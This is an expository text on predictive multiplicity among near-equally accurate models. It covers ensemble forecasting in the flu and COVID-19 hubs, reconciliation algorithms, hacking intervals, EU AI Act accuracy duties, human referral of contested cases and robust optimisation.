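A is slightly better than B, so Bayesian model averaging gives it practically all the weight. Stacking keeps both, because each does well on the days when the other does badly. Stacking is usually more sensible for a Rashomon set, since a small difference in loss doesn't justify discarding a model that makes different mistakes. But stacking has to estimate its weights, and with little data the estimated weights can predict worse than equal weights, which is known as the combination puzzle. In this example, equal weights would be almost as good as the best ones.

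### The record of the forecast hubs

On November 11, 2026, the FluSight ensemble combined 46 forecasts from 36 groups, according to CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026). Teams can submit models of any quality, so the ensemble's members are not a Rashomon set in the strict sense. CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* reports that nine of the 28 models evaluated for 2023–24 did worse than a baseline that carries the latest week's number forward, and that the ensemble beat 27 of the 28.

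In the two seasons before that, it was the second and then the fifth most accurate model, according to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*. For 2024–25, Delphi's *season summary 2025*, by a participating team at Carnegie Mellon University, gives these average interval scores:

| Forecast hub | Ensemble | Best individual model |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza | 140.8 | 128.6 (PSI-PROF) |
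| COVID-19 | 35.2 | 37.8 (UMass-ar6_pooled) |

The flu ensemble's average score was about 9% worse than the best model's, while the COVID-19 ensemble beat all of its member models. Delphi warns that scores vary so much between forecasts that a few large errors can strongly affect these averages.

*A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) covers ten seasons up to 2024–25 and reports that the FluSight ensemble was among the top forecasts every year. No type of model was consistently best. The top individual model was UMass-flusion in 2023–24 and PSI-PROF in 2024–25, and nobody could have been sure of either beforehand. A health department that uses the ensemble gets somewhat less accurate forecasts than the season's best model would give, but avoids the risk of choosing a model that does worse than the baseline.

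A good enough single model can still beat an ensemble. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that repeatedly rewrites forecasting programs and keeps the changes that improve their scores. Its COVID-19 forecasts for 2024–25 averaged a score of 26, against 29 for the official ensemble (lower is better). The test was retrospective and used data available on May 1, 2025, whereas the hub's teams had to forecast from early reports that hospitals later revised. That may account for part of the gap, since Delphi found that using revised data improved one of its flu models by about 20%. In a shorter test, 14 of the system's programs beat the ensemble, and ten of those merged ideas from two existing methods, which is another way to draw on several models.

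### Averaging over a Rashomon set

The hubs collect whatever models teams send in. Edelhertz, Nguyen and McCormick instead averaged over a Rashomon set in *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (2026). They wanted to know whether averaging makes predictions more stable, meaning that they change less when the training data change slightly.

The usual tool for this is bagging, which trains the same algorithm on many random resamples of the data and averages the results. Edelhertz and colleagues used a variant called subbagging, with 500 models each trained on a random half of the data. For the Rashomon ensemble, they used SORTD to list roughly the 5,000 best decision trees. They capped the number of trees because a fixed tolerance might admit thousands of trees on the full data but only tens after some cases were removed.

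Many of the trees were redundant. On home-equity loan data, 5,497 trees produced only 347 different sets of predictions. Edelhertz and colleagues merged the duplicates and grouped similar trees into 50 clusters before taking a majority vote, so that the most common pattern of predictions would not dominate.

They then removed 1,000 of the 7,844 training cases at random, rebuilt everything and checked which predictions for the test cases had changed. They did this 200 times. They ran similar tests on COMPAS and on an artificial data set designed to produce many conflicting near-optimal trees. The table shows how often a prediction changed, first on average and then for the least stable test case:

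| Data set | Single best tree | Subbagging | Rashomon ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity loans | 4.1% (worst case 59%) | 0.5% (56%) | 0.5% (62%) |
| Artificial data | 27.5% (96%) | 3.3% (86%) | 8.0% (69%) |
| COMPAS | 9.1% (62%) | 6.7% (57%) | 5.2% (69%) |

Both ensembles made the average prediction more stable. But on the loan and COMPAS data, the Rashomon ensemble's least stable prediction changed more often than the single tree's. Both ensembles raised accuracy from 78% to about 97% on the artificial data but hardly changed it on the loan and COMPAS data.

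Removing training cases affects a Rashomon ensemble differently from a bagged one. Each tree in the class stays the same, and only its loss changes. Trees that remain in the set make the same predictions as before, so the vote changes only because trees near the loss threshold enter or leave the set.

Combining the trees helps only if they disagree on some inputs. Edelhertz and colleagues cite Krogh and Vedelsby, who made this observation about predictors in general in 1994. However, stability didn't reliably improve more in sets where the trees disagreed more.

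Either kind of ensemble can also make a stable model less stable. In a separate test, Edelhertz and colleagues predicted causes of death from interviews with relatives. Removing one of 6,115 training records changed 0.2% of a single decision tree's predictions but 1.3% of the subbagged version's. Choosing the records for each resample at random adds noise, which outweighs the benefit when the model is already stable. With larger changes to the data, subbagging the same tree reduced the share of changed predictions from 31.7% to 12.5%.

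Edelhertz and colleagues conclude that the Rashomon ensemble is promising but can't generally replace subbagging. Subbagging has the further advantage of working with almost any model class. They could test the Rashomon ensemble only on small decision trees, because few other classes allow a complete enumeration of the near-optimal models.

### Objections to combining

An average or a majority vote can hide how much the models disagree. Forecasts of 49 and 51 have the same average as forecasts of 0 and 100, and a 26–25 vote gives a loan applicant the same answer as a unanimous one. The simplest remedy is to publish the spread or the vote count with the result.

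Some ways of combining probability forecasts preserve the disagreement between models. Suppose one model gives an interval of 30 to 50 admissions and another gives 50 to 70. Averaging the endpoints gives 40 to 60, which is no wider than either. A linear pool averages the probabilities instead, so it covers the whole range from 30 to 70. *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* compared such methods on two seasons of flu forecasts. The linear pools' 95% intervals contained the outcome 96% of the time, compared with 81% for the median method and 78% for averaged endpoints.

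Combined models are also harder to explain. A rejected applicant can follow one small tree from top to bottom, but not a vote among 50 trees. This is mostly not a problem for linear regressions, because their average is another linear regression whose weights are the averages of the original weights. Ganesh and colleagues add that training many models can take a lot of computation.

A more awkward problem is that an average can describe a future that none of the models predicts. If one model forecasts a rise and another an equal fall, the average is flat. Or take two forecasts of hospital admissions over five weeks:

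| Forecast | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 300 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Model B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 | 100 |
| Average | 100 | 200 | 100 | 200 | 100 |

Both models forecast a single peak of 300, but the average of their weekly forecasts has two peaks of 200. If the models are equally likely to be right, this average has the lowest expected squared error for each week, yet a hospital that used it to prepare 200 beds would be 100 short whichever model was right. The hospital needs to know the height of the peak, so it should combine the models' forecasts of that height, which gives 300.

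Averaging week by week may partly explain why the FluSight ensemble has trouble with turning points. CDC reports that the ensemble's 50% interval missed both the rise in November 2023 and the decline in January 2024. Averaging can't be the whole reason, because Delphi found that individual models' errors were also about twice as large around the peak.

Someone still has to decide which models to combine. Becker and colleagues call the hubs' combinations "ensembles of opportunity" because they depend on which teams happen to take part. Eight of the models on the CDC's November 2026 list have "ensemble" in their names, so some methods may count several times.

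Near-identical models can pull an average toward their shared forecast. If three almost identical models forecast 60 and a fourth forecasts 40, the average is 55, but it would be 50 if the copies counted once. *A Cluster-Aggregate-Pool (CAP) ensemble algorithm for improved forecast performance of influenza-like illness* addresses this by grouping similar forecasts and combining each group before combining the groups. The method improved calibration, the match between forecast probabilities and how often events occur, by about 10%.

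The choice of models matters less as their number grows. In Becker and colleagues' data, larger ensembles performed more alike whichever models they contained, though partly because they shared more members. But models that perform similarly can also make similar mistakes. If every model forecasts about 60 admissions and 48 patients arrive, the forecasts have almost no spread, so averaging them removes almost none of the error.

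## The case for reconciling the models

*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) proposes correcting models that disagree, rather than averaging their forecasts and leaving the models unchanged. If one model gives much higher probabilities than another for the same large group of people, at least one of them must be wrong about that group. Counting how often the outcome occurs in the group shows which one, and correcting that model makes it more accurate. Repeating this eventually produces two models that agree about nearly everyone.

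### The reference class problem

Suppose a life insurer wants to know the probability that Alice will die within the next year. Nobody can measure it directly, because the year happens only once and Alice will either die or not. The insurer can only count deaths among people like her. Alice is a 65-year-old woman with high blood pressure, and perhaps 2% of such women die within a year. She is also a non-smoker who runs marathons, and perhaps 0.5% of such people die within a year. If the insurer uses everything it knows about her, the group will contain only Alice.

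Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A reference class is the group whose frequency is used as the individual's probability, and one person belongs to many groups with different frequencies. Hans Reichenbach stated the problem in 1949. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) regards probabilities as something people construct, and argues that the reference class problem isn't really a problem. If so, the insurer hasn't overlooked a true probability for Alice, but it still has to quote her a price, and 2% and 0.5% imply different prices.

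A statistical model that gives Alice a single number doesn't solve the reference class problem, because another model that is just as accurate may group people differently and give her a different number. Roth and colleagues therefore treat predictive multiplicity as a close relative of that problem. They use the disagreement to choose the reference class. The people about whom two models disagree form a group, and if the group is large, we can measure how often the outcome occurs in it.

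### How the algorithm works

The user chooses a gap γ, beyond which two predictions count as conflicting, and a share α of conflicting cases that is small enough to accept. (Roth and colleagues write ε for the gap, which is also the usual symbol for a Rashomon set's tolerance.) The algorithm also needs fresh data with known outcomes, meaning data that neither model saw in training. It then works as follows:

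1. Collect the cases where the two predicted probabilities differ by more than γ. If they make up less than a share α of all cases, stop.
2. Split these cases into two groups, one where the first model's prediction is higher and one where the second model's is.
3. In each group, compare each model's average prediction with the observed frequency of the outcome. Square the difference and multiply it by the group's share of all cases.
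4. Take the model and group with the largest result. Add the difference to all of that model's predictions in that group, so that their average matches the observed frequency.
5. Go back to step 1 with the corrected model.

For example, suppose model A's predictions average 0.70 on 20% of cases, model B's average 0.30 on the same cases, and the outcome occurs in 45% of them. On average, A is 0.25 too high and B is 0.15 too low, so the algorithm subtracts 0.25 from each of A's predictions in the group. A prediction of 0.80 becomes 0.55. The correction lowers A's mean squared error over all cases by 0.20 × 0.25² = 0.0125.

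If A's predictions were 0.40 above B's for everyone in the group, they are now 0.15 above. With γ = 0.2, the models no longer conflict on this group. With γ = 0.1, they still do, so the next round raises B's predictions by 0.15, which lowers B's error by 0.20 × 0.15² = 0.0045.

### Why it must stop

Let Δ be the observed frequency in the group minus the model's average prediction there. For a person with prediction f and outcome y, which is 1 or 0, the squared error after the correction is

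(f + Δ − y)² = (f − y)² + 2Δ(f − y) + Δ²

The average of f − y over the group is −Δ, so the last two terms average −2Δ² + Δ² = −Δ². If the group is a fraction μ of all cases, the overall mean squared error falls by μΔ².

This reduction can't be arbitrarily small. While the algorithm is running, at least a share α of cases are in conflict, so the larger of the two groups contains at least α/2. Within that group, one model is always higher by more than γ, so the averages also differ by more than γ. The observed frequency can't be within γ/2 of both. At least one model is therefore off by γ/2 or more, and correcting it lowers its error by at least

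(α/2) × (γ/2)² = αγ²/8

Roth and colleagues round each correction to a grid of fixed values, which costs at most half of this reduction. Each round therefore lowers one model's mean squared error by at least αγ²/16. Since that error can't fall below zero, the number of rounds is at most

16(B₁ + B₂) / (αγ²)

where B₁ and B₂ are the two models' initial errors. With α = 0.05, γ = 0.2 and errors of 0.2 each, the limit is 3,200 rounds. In practice the algorithm needs far fewer, because most corrections are much larger than the minimum. The correction to A above was 100 times the minimum for these settings.

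The reconciled models must also roughly agree about every large reference class. For a class that contains a share s of the population, their average predictions differ by at most α/s + γ. If α and γ are both 0.01, this bound is six percentage points for a class with 20% of the population. For a class with 1%, it is 101 points, which is uninformative because average predictions can't differ by more than 100.

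This is compatible with the many near-optimal models that other researchers have counted, because they counted models within a fixed class, and a corrected model usually lies outside it. For example, an eight-leaf tree no longer has just eight leaves once it includes a correction for the people about whom another tree disagrees. To find out whether the correction applies to a new applicant, a lender has to run both original trees. Someone who chose a small tree because people can read it may not want to lose that readability.

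### Agreement on probabilities and agreement on actions

If one model predicts that a patient has a 0.49 probability of illness and another predicts 0.51, the models nearly agree, but they lead to opposite decisions at a hospital that treats every patient with a predicted probability above 0.50.

Reconciliation can also make decisions worse. Du, Ngo and Wu (2024), in *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making*, prove this with an example that has two equally common types of patient. With one choice of numbers, and γ below 0.2, it looks like this:

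| Patients | Share who are ill | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 1 after reconciliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First type | 0% | 0.4 (don't treat) | 0.6 (treat) | 0.6 (treat) |
| Second type | 100% | 0.2 (don't treat) | 0.4 (don't treat) | 0.4 (don't treat) |

Model 2's predictions are higher than model 1's for every patient, so the whole population is a single disputed group. Half the patients are ill. Model 2's predictions average 0.5, which matches that rate, and model 1's average 0.3, so the algorithm adds 0.2 to all of model 1's predictions. Model 1's mean squared error falls from 0.40 to 0.36, and the two models now agree perfectly. However, model 1 used to lead to the wrong decision for half the patients, and now it does for all of them. The example is artificial, since both models give healthy patients higher probabilities than ill ones, but it shows that lower squared error doesn't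 guarantee better decisions.

Du and colleagues therefore extend the method with an algorithm called ReDCal, which also uses the costs of each possible action:

1. Find a large group for whom the two models lead to different actions. Leave out people for whom the choice hardly matters according to both models.
2. In that group, compare how much better one action is than the other according to each model and according to the observed outcomes. Shift the predictions of the model that is further off, so that their average matches the outcomes.
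3. Divide the group by the action that the corrected model now recommends. Wherever the average prediction still doesn't match the outcomes, correct it again.

In the example, the models lead to different actions only for the first type of patient. ReDCal lowers model 2's prediction for these patients from 0.6 to 0, so the hospital no longer treats healthy people. Patients of the second type still go untreated, because both models lead to the same action for them.

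Du and colleagues prove that ReDCal produces models with lower squared error that recommend the same actions for nearly everyone, except where the choice hardly matters. The loss from decisions can rise slightly, but the user can set the limit on this increase as low as they like.

ReDCal was tested on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and on images of skin lesions with seven possible diagnoses. In both tests, it reduced the loss from decisions on new images more than the original algorithm did, but reduced squared error less. On ImageNet, the original algorithm sometimes increased the loss from decisions. The losses assigned to decisions were random numbers for ImageNet and medically motivated values with random noise for the skin lesions, so the tests don't show how much a real hospital would gain.

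### Tests on real data

The original proposal contained no experiments. Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) ran some in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, using COMPAS, Adult, German Credit, a data set on crime rates in 1,994 American communities, and census survey data from Florida. They took three questions from the survey: whether someone earns over $50,000, whether they lived at the same address a year earlier, and whether they commute for more than 20 minutes.

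They built pairs of models in three ways: two types of model trained on the same data, the same type trained on separate groups of people, and the same type trained on separate sets of predictors. They kept a pair if the models' mean squared errors were within 0.05 of each other and their predictions differed by more than 0.2 on at least 5% of cases. This is a loose standard of equal accuracy, since one model could have an error of 0.15 and the other 0.20. They trained the models on 60% of the data, reconciled them on 20% and tested the results on the rest.

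In 4,517 runs, the algorithm always finished within seven rounds, although the theoretical limits ranged from 344 to 5,256. Disagreement on the test data fell in every run, and to zero in nearly all of them. The minimum, median and maximum squared error across runs were also lower after reconciliation on every data set. This is good evidence that the method can make two models agree without losing accuracy.

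It's less clear that reconciliation beats simpler remedies. To combine more than two models, Behzad and colleagues reconciled two of them, kept one of the results, reconciled it with a third model, and so on. They compared the final model's squared error with that of four alternatives:

| Alternative | Squared error of sequential reconciliation, compared with the alternative |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.032 lower |
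| A random model for each person | 0.012 lower |
| One random model for everyone | 0.012 lower |
| Average of the models (crime rates only) | 0.130 higher |

Comparing reconciliation with a majority vote on squared error probably makes reconciliation look better than it is, because the vote gives only a yes or no and squared error heavily penalises a wrong one. Behzad and colleagues averaged the models' predictions only for crime rates, where averaging did much better. They suggest that a correction may sometimes overshoot the right value.

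In the earlier example, averaging the two models would have achieved most of the benefit of reconciliation. If A predicts 0.70 and B predicts 0.30 for everyone in the disputed group, their average is 0.50. Using that average instead of A lowers the mean squared error by 0.0120 without any new data, compared with 0.0125 for the correction. Reconciliation has a larger advantage over averaging when one model is nearly right and the other is far off.

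Behzad and colleagues also tested reconciliation by replacing the models with random predictors one at a time. Sequential reconciliation predicted well as long as one real model remained, while two or three random predictors could spoil the majority vote. They also prove that if one model is good, the final error is at most that model's error plus 4γ + 3α. At their settings, the added terms total 0.95, and the error can't exceed 1 anyway, so the experiment is much better evidence than the theorem.

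Some models come to agree without any reconciliation. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) considers two models trained on independent samples and uses their average in its proofs. For squared error, the identity behind averaging implies that

mean squared gap between two models = 4 × (their average loss − loss of their averaged forecast)

If averaging the two models hardly improves on them, their predictions must be close for most people. The paper proves that the gap between predictions shrinks toward zero as developers stack more models, run more rounds of boosting, or search over larger neural networks or deeper regression trees. A developer who has the resources to use these methods may have little disagreement left to reconcile.

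### The choice of starting pair

The models that come out of reconciliation can depend on which ones went in. The earlier example of 100 points from Marx and colleagues shows this. Here are three of its tied linear classifiers, P, Q and R, with 1 for a positive prediction:

| Features | Truth | P | Q | R | P and Q reconciled | P and R reconciled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No, no | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
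| No, yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Yes, no | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Yes, yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

P is higher than Q on one of the two combinations where they conflict and lower on the other, so the algorithm treats the combinations as separate groups and corrects one model in each, which makes both models perfect. P and R also conflict on two combinations, but P is higher on both, so the algorithm puts both combinations into one group. Half the points in this group are positive, and both models end up predicting 0.5 for all of them. P and R now agree everywhere, and their squared error has fallen from 0.25 to 0.125, but the two features would classify all 50 points in the group perfectly.

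Behzad and colleagues found that order matters on real data too. On Adult, reconciling the same kind of collection gave a final squared error of 0.155 in one order and 0.146 in another. On COMPAS, the ambiguity and discrepancy that remained could differ by more than 0.1 between orders. They measure both by the size of the differences between predicted probabilities. A company that reconciles its models therefore still has to make an arbitrary choice of order, though this probably matters less than an arbitrary choice of model.

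### Enough data in the disputed region

A correction is only as accurate as the measured frequency it is based on. German Credit has 1,000 people, of whom Behzad and colleagues had 200 for reconciliation. A disputed group with 5% of those 200 contains ten people, and the standard error of a frequency measured on ten people can be as high as 0.16. If the model is off by less than the standard error, correcting it will on average make it worse.

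Roth and colleagues prove that their results carry over from a sample to the population, but the proof requires a lot of data. To be 95% confident that the final models differ by more than 0.2 on at most 10% of people, we would need more than 50 million fresh cases by their formula with α = 0.05. The largest set in the tests above had about 20,000. They call the required amount remarkably small because it doesn't grow with the complexity of the models. The number is large mainly because the proof allows for thousands of rounds. With a limit of seven rounds, fixed in advance, the same argument requires fewer than 10,000 cases, provided the models agree on the sample by then.

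Reconciling a third model, or a hundredth, would normally take new data each time, because repeated corrections on the same data start to fit its chance patterns. Roth and colleagues suggest attaching one fixed data set to a model and letting anyone challenge the model's predictions for any group. The procedure adds random noise to its measurements, which keeps challengers from exploiting quirks of the data, and it accepts a challenge only if the group and the error are both large enough. Every accepted challenge lowers the squared error by at least a minimum amount, so the number of accepted challenges is limited. The number of challenges that one data set can handle grows exponentially with its size. But the data needed also grow with 1/γ⁶, so halving the gap γ takes 64 times as many cases.

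### Agreement and truth

Roth and colleagues say explicitly that their method guarantees agreement, not truth. They compare two worlds. In one, the probability of rain is 50% every day. In the other, God chose half of all days at random before time began, and it is certain to rain on exactly those days. A forecaster who has only the date to predict from cannot distinguish these worlds using any record of past weather. Two models that both predict 50% agree in either world, although in the second the true probability is always 0 or 1.

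The reconciliation algorithm stops once the models agree, even where better predictions are possible. In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) point out that models with the same bias don't conflict, so reconciliation leaves the bias in place. They reconcile a whole collection of good models, starting with the pairs that disagree most, and check each correction on held-out data. This often brings ambiguity and discrepancy close to zero.

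To deal with shared bias, Haghighat and colleagues add a step that doesn't require the models to disagree. For each new person, they look at the most similar people in the held-out data. If a model's predictions for those people are mostly too low or mostly too high, they shift its prediction for the new person, unless the shift would increase the error among the similar people.

Another of their steps is riskier. They treat an outcome as an outlier when it contradicts the good models' average prediction, and can reverse it in the training data before retraining the models. This makes sense for recording errors. But if people in some group have a true risk of 5%, one in twenty of them will have the outcome. Reversing those cases would increase agreement by removing the evidence against the models, and would make the models predict a risk of zero.

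Finally, two reconciled models may still disagree about some people. Roth and colleagues imagine one such person, Kasey, who is in the 1% for whom the models differ. It doesn't help Kasey that the models agree about the other 99%. Roth and colleagues reply that such people are few enough for an institution to treat them differently, for instance by asking a panel of experts or by using whichever prediction is more favourable to the person.

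## The case for letting disagreement shape the decision

Choosing, averaging and reconciling all replace a set of conflicting predictions with one. Some researchers object that the conflict is useful information. If the near-optimal models put a patient's risk anywhere between 10% and 50%, a doctor who sees only the average of 30% doesn't know how much that figure depends on the choice of model. A decision-maker can instead report the range, refer the case to a person, prepare for the worst case or draw lots.

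### The range of variable importance

The COMPAS data in earlier examples are named after a commercial program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Its formula is secret, so outsiders can't look up how much it relies on race or sex, either directly or through correlated variables. Fisher and colleagues tried to find out by training models to imitate it. They used data on 3,373 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and had the models predict the COMPAS score for violent reoffending rather than whether the person actually reoffended.

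They then looked at all the models in their class whose loss was within about 10% of the reference model's. For each group of variables, they computed the lowest and highest reliance in this set. (Reliance is the factor by which a model's loss grows when one scrambles the variables.)

| Variables | Reliance of the reference model | Range across the Rashomon set |
|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 |
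| Age, prior offences and whether the charge is a felony | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 |

Among models that imitate COMPAS about equally well, one could ignore race and sex entirely, while scrambling them could raise another's loss by as much as 56%. Someone who saw only the reference model, whose loss rises by 9%, would conclude that race and sex hardly matter. So we can't tell from the data whether COMPAS uses them moderately or not at all. But the range for age, prior offences and the type of charge doesn't overlap with the range for race and sex, so every good imitation relies more on the first group than on the second.

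Applying this to COMPAS itself requires assuming that the class contains a good imitation that relies on these variables as much as COMPAS does. Fisher and colleagues simulated a wrong model class by fitting straight lines to increasingly curved relationships. At moderate curvature, their intervals still contained the true reliance often enough, while standard intervals had started to fail. With stronger curvature, both failed. Their intervals were typically two to four times as wide as the standard ones.

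A wide range can also mean that two variables carry the same information, as in the regression with two highly correlated predictors. For age and wealth, Fisher and colleagues suggest scrambling wealth only among people of the same age, which measures how much a model relies on the information wealth adds beyond age.

### Hacking intervals

Coker, Rudin and King (2018), in *A Theory of Statistical Inference for Ensuring the Robustness of Scientific Results*, extend this idea to any number that an analyst might report. They ask whether another honest researcher, making different but reasonable choices, would reach a different conclusion. The smallest and largest values that such researchers could obtain form what they call a hacking interval. ("Hacking" here doesn't imply dishonesty.)

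One way to define "reasonable" is to list the permitted choices. For instance, a nearest-neighbour model predicts the outcome of a new case by averaging the outcomes of the k most similar known cases. In one example, k = 5 fits the data best and predicts 0.60, but values of k from 3 to 7 give predictions between 0.57 and 0.70. The alternative is to accept any model whose loss stays below a limit. The hacking interval is then the range of results across a Rashomon set.

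Coker and colleagues derive an exact formula for least squares. Let b be the estimated weight of some variable, such as a medical treatment, and let s be its standard error. Let d be the number of cases minus the number of weights, and let the squared error exceed the minimum by at most a fraction r. The formula can then be written as

hacking interval = b ± s√(rd)

The usual 95% confidence interval is roughly b ± 2s. With a 10% tolerance, the hacking interval matches it when d is about 40. When d is 400, the hacking interval extends 6.3 standard errors each way, so it is about three times as wide as the confidence interval. At that value of d, if b is 2.0 and s is 0.1, the confidence interval runs from 1.8 to 2.2 and the hacking interval from about 1.4 to 2.6.

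We can also calculate how much accuracy an analyst would have to give up to make the effect vanish. Setting the lower end to zero gives r = (b/s)²/d, which is 1 in this example. The squared error would have to double, so no one could reasonably dismiss the effect by choosing other weights.

A confidence interval shrinks toward a point as data are added, but a hacking interval with a fixed r does not, because √d grows about as fast as s falls. This makes sense if the interval is meant to cover differences in judgement, which more data don't remove. But with a large sample, the interval also includes models that the evidence has clearly ruled out, which is the general weakness of fixed tolerances.

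Some conclusions hold across all reasonable choices. Coker and colleagues cite a study of smoking and bone fractures in women that paired smokers with similar non-smokers. The women could be paired in many ways, but among all reasonable pairings with at least 30 pairs in which only one woman had a fracture, the highest p-value was 0.003, so the choice of pairs couldn't have produced the result.

In other cases the range is too wide to use. One data set has 19 measurements of winged aphids, and the task is to pick the four that best summarise the rest. Fourteen published methods had picked sets whose losses differed by up to 7.65 on a scale of 0 to 100. With that much tolerance, more than 92% of the 3,876 possible sets qualify. A biologist who wanted to know which measurements matter has learned that this can't be determined from these data at that tolerance. But the range doesn't help someone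 who must choose four measurements.

### Conflicting predictions under the EU AI Act

A rejected applicant wants to know about their own case, not just the range of results across a study. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* that European law already points toward considering individual cases. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, puts extra duties on companies that provide "high-risk" systems, including many of those used in education and hiring.

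Frohnapfel and colleagues conclude from three parts of the EU AI Act that one overall accuracy figure isn't enough. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" but doesn't define accuracy, and the European Commission has told standards bodies that it means more than the share of correct predictions. Annex IV requires a provider's technical documentation to give the "degrees of accuracy for specific persons". Article 13 requires the provider to inform users of the system, when appropriate, about its performance for specific persons. Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that if half of the equally accurate models would invite an applicant to an interview and half would not, such models can't make a reliable prediction about that applicant.

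The legal argument is open to challenge. The full phrase in both provisions is "specific persons or groups of persons", so a provider could argue that separate accuracy figures for men and women, or for age groups, are enough. Frohnapfel and colleagues acknowledge that the Act doesn't say which persons to assess, and that some of their advice goes beyond what the Act requires. When they wrote, standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that will govern how providers measure accuracy.

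For one person, they measure the conflict ratio, the share of models in the minority. It is 0 if all the models agree and 0.5 if they split evenly. For a whole data set, they use δ-ambiguity, the share of people whose conflict ratio is above a chosen level δ. With δ = 0, this is ordinary ambiguity. In the earlier example of models A, B and C, all five contested cases split two to one, so their conflict ratio is 1/3. The δ-ambiguity is therefore 50% at δ = 0 and zero at δ = 0.4. δ-ambiguity fixes a defect of ordinary ambiguity, which treats one dissenting model among thousands the same as an even split.

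A provider needs a set of near-equal models to calculate these measures. Frohnapfel and colleagues suggest retraining the model with different settings, random seeds and resampled data. They tested this on artificial data in which half the points lay in a region with evenly mixed outcomes. Even 10,000 decision trees trained on the same sample missed much of the conflict there, while 200 trees trained on resampled data came close to the correct conflict ratios.

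They also compared retraining with the complete sets of small trees that TreeFARMS finds. On COMPAS, ambiguity was 48% across 500 retrained trees and 52% across the complete set of more than two million. Above δ = 0, the retrained sets sometimes gave values that were too high, because ordinary training produces some trees more often than others. Still, a few hundred varied models seem to be enough for a useful estimate, at least for small trees.

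What these conflicts mean depends on the tolerance, which was ten percentage points in the tests on artificial and employment data. The best tree for the employment data was right 78% of the time, so trees that were right only 68% of the time also counted as near-optimal. An applicant has less reason to call a rejection arbitrary if only the less accurate trees would have accepted them.

The conflict ratio also doesn't measure how often the models are right about a person, since near-equal models can agree on a very uncertain prediction. If 60% of people with the same credit history repay their loans, every good model may predict repayment for all of them, and 40% of these predictions will be wrong. A provider should therefore report the estimated probability along with the conflict ratio.

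### Referring contested cases to a person

Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend that people, rather than the system alone, decide the cases with the most conflict. Cooper and co-authors (2024) had already proposed an ensemble that makes no prediction when its members are too inconsistent.

Banerjee and colleagues point out that such a system can fail by sending a correct prediction for review, which wastes a reviewer's time, or by letting a wrong one through. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applications. Its near-equal models disagree on 150 of them, and the majority vote is wrong on 60 of those. The models agree on the other 850 but are wrong on 40 of them. A review costs 20, an uncorrected mistake costs 200, and the reviewers are always right.

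| Applications reviewed | Cost of reviews | Cost of remaining mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| The 150 contested ones | 3,000 | 8,000 | 11,000 |
| All 1,000 | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 |

Reviewing the contested applications nearly halves the total cost. But the lender still makes 40 mistakes, and looking for conflict will never reveal them.

Banerjee and colleagues try to catch some of these mistakes with a more sensitive score. They take the distance between the models' average probability and 50%, then subtract how much each model's prediction typically moves when the input changes slightly. Cases with low scores go to a reviewer. The system can therefore refer a case even when all the models agree, if their average probability is close to 50% or a small change in the input would alter their predictions.

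They tested the score on language models fine-tuned for four tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. Each combination of task and model type had 100 models that performed almost equally well. Far fewer mistakes escaped review with an ensemble than with one model, and referrals increased only moderately. With strict thresholds, the share of mistakes that escaped review fell close to zero in some settings. Ensembles of modest size did nearly as well as all 100 models, though they typically missed somewhat more mistakes.

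Both the table and these tests assume that the reviewer gets every case right. But two loan officers may decide the same application differently, in which case referral only replaces an arbitrary choice of model with one of officer. Referral helps most when the reviewer can get information the models don't have, for example by phoning the applicant. Reviewers' time is also limited. With an ambiguity of 52%, as on COMPAS, referring every contested case would mean reviewing more than half of all cases. An institution can use a conflict ratio to start with the cases on which the models are most evenly split.

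### Acting on the worst case

Reviewers can't settle every disagreement. Suppose a flood barrier would cost a town 5, and a flood without it would cause damage of 100. Two models that perform almost equally well put the probability of a flood at 2% and 7%.

| Choice | Expected cost if the probability is 2% | Expected cost if it is 7% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Don't build | 2 | 7 | 4.5 |

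The barrier costs 5, so a town that goes by the average expected loss of 4.5 will not build it, while a town that prepares for the worst case, an expected loss of 7, will.

Choosing the action whose worst result is least bad is called robust optimisation. The user has to specify which situations to prepare for, and these form the uncertainty set. Tulabandhula and Rudin (2014), in *Robust Optimization using Machine Learning for Uncertainty Sets*, propose building it from a Rashomon set. One of their methods works as follows:

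1. Collect every model in the class that has a low enough loss on past data.
2. Compute each model's prediction for the new situation.
3. Add a margin above and below each prediction, because even a good model makes errors.
4. Combine all these intervals into one uncertainty set.
5. Choose the action that does best if the worst outcome in the set occurs.

If two good models forecast returns of 4% and 6% on an investment, and their errors are usually within three points, the uncertainty set runs from 1% to 9%. Without that three-point margin, the set would cover only 4% to 6% and leave out most of the ordinary uncertainty. Tulabandhula and Rudin prove that, under certain assumptions, the actual outcome will lie in such a set with high probability.

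The main example is an investor who wants the least risky portfolio that returns at least some minimum. To keep the numbers simple, we can set the minimum at 3% and ignore the margins. One model forecasts 6% for asset A and 2% for asset B, while another forecasts 2% for A and 5% for B. The average forecast for A is 4%, so an investor who used the averages could put everything into A, but would earn only 2% if the second model were right. To reach 3% under both models, the investor must diversify, putting between 25% and 67% of the money into A and the rest into B.

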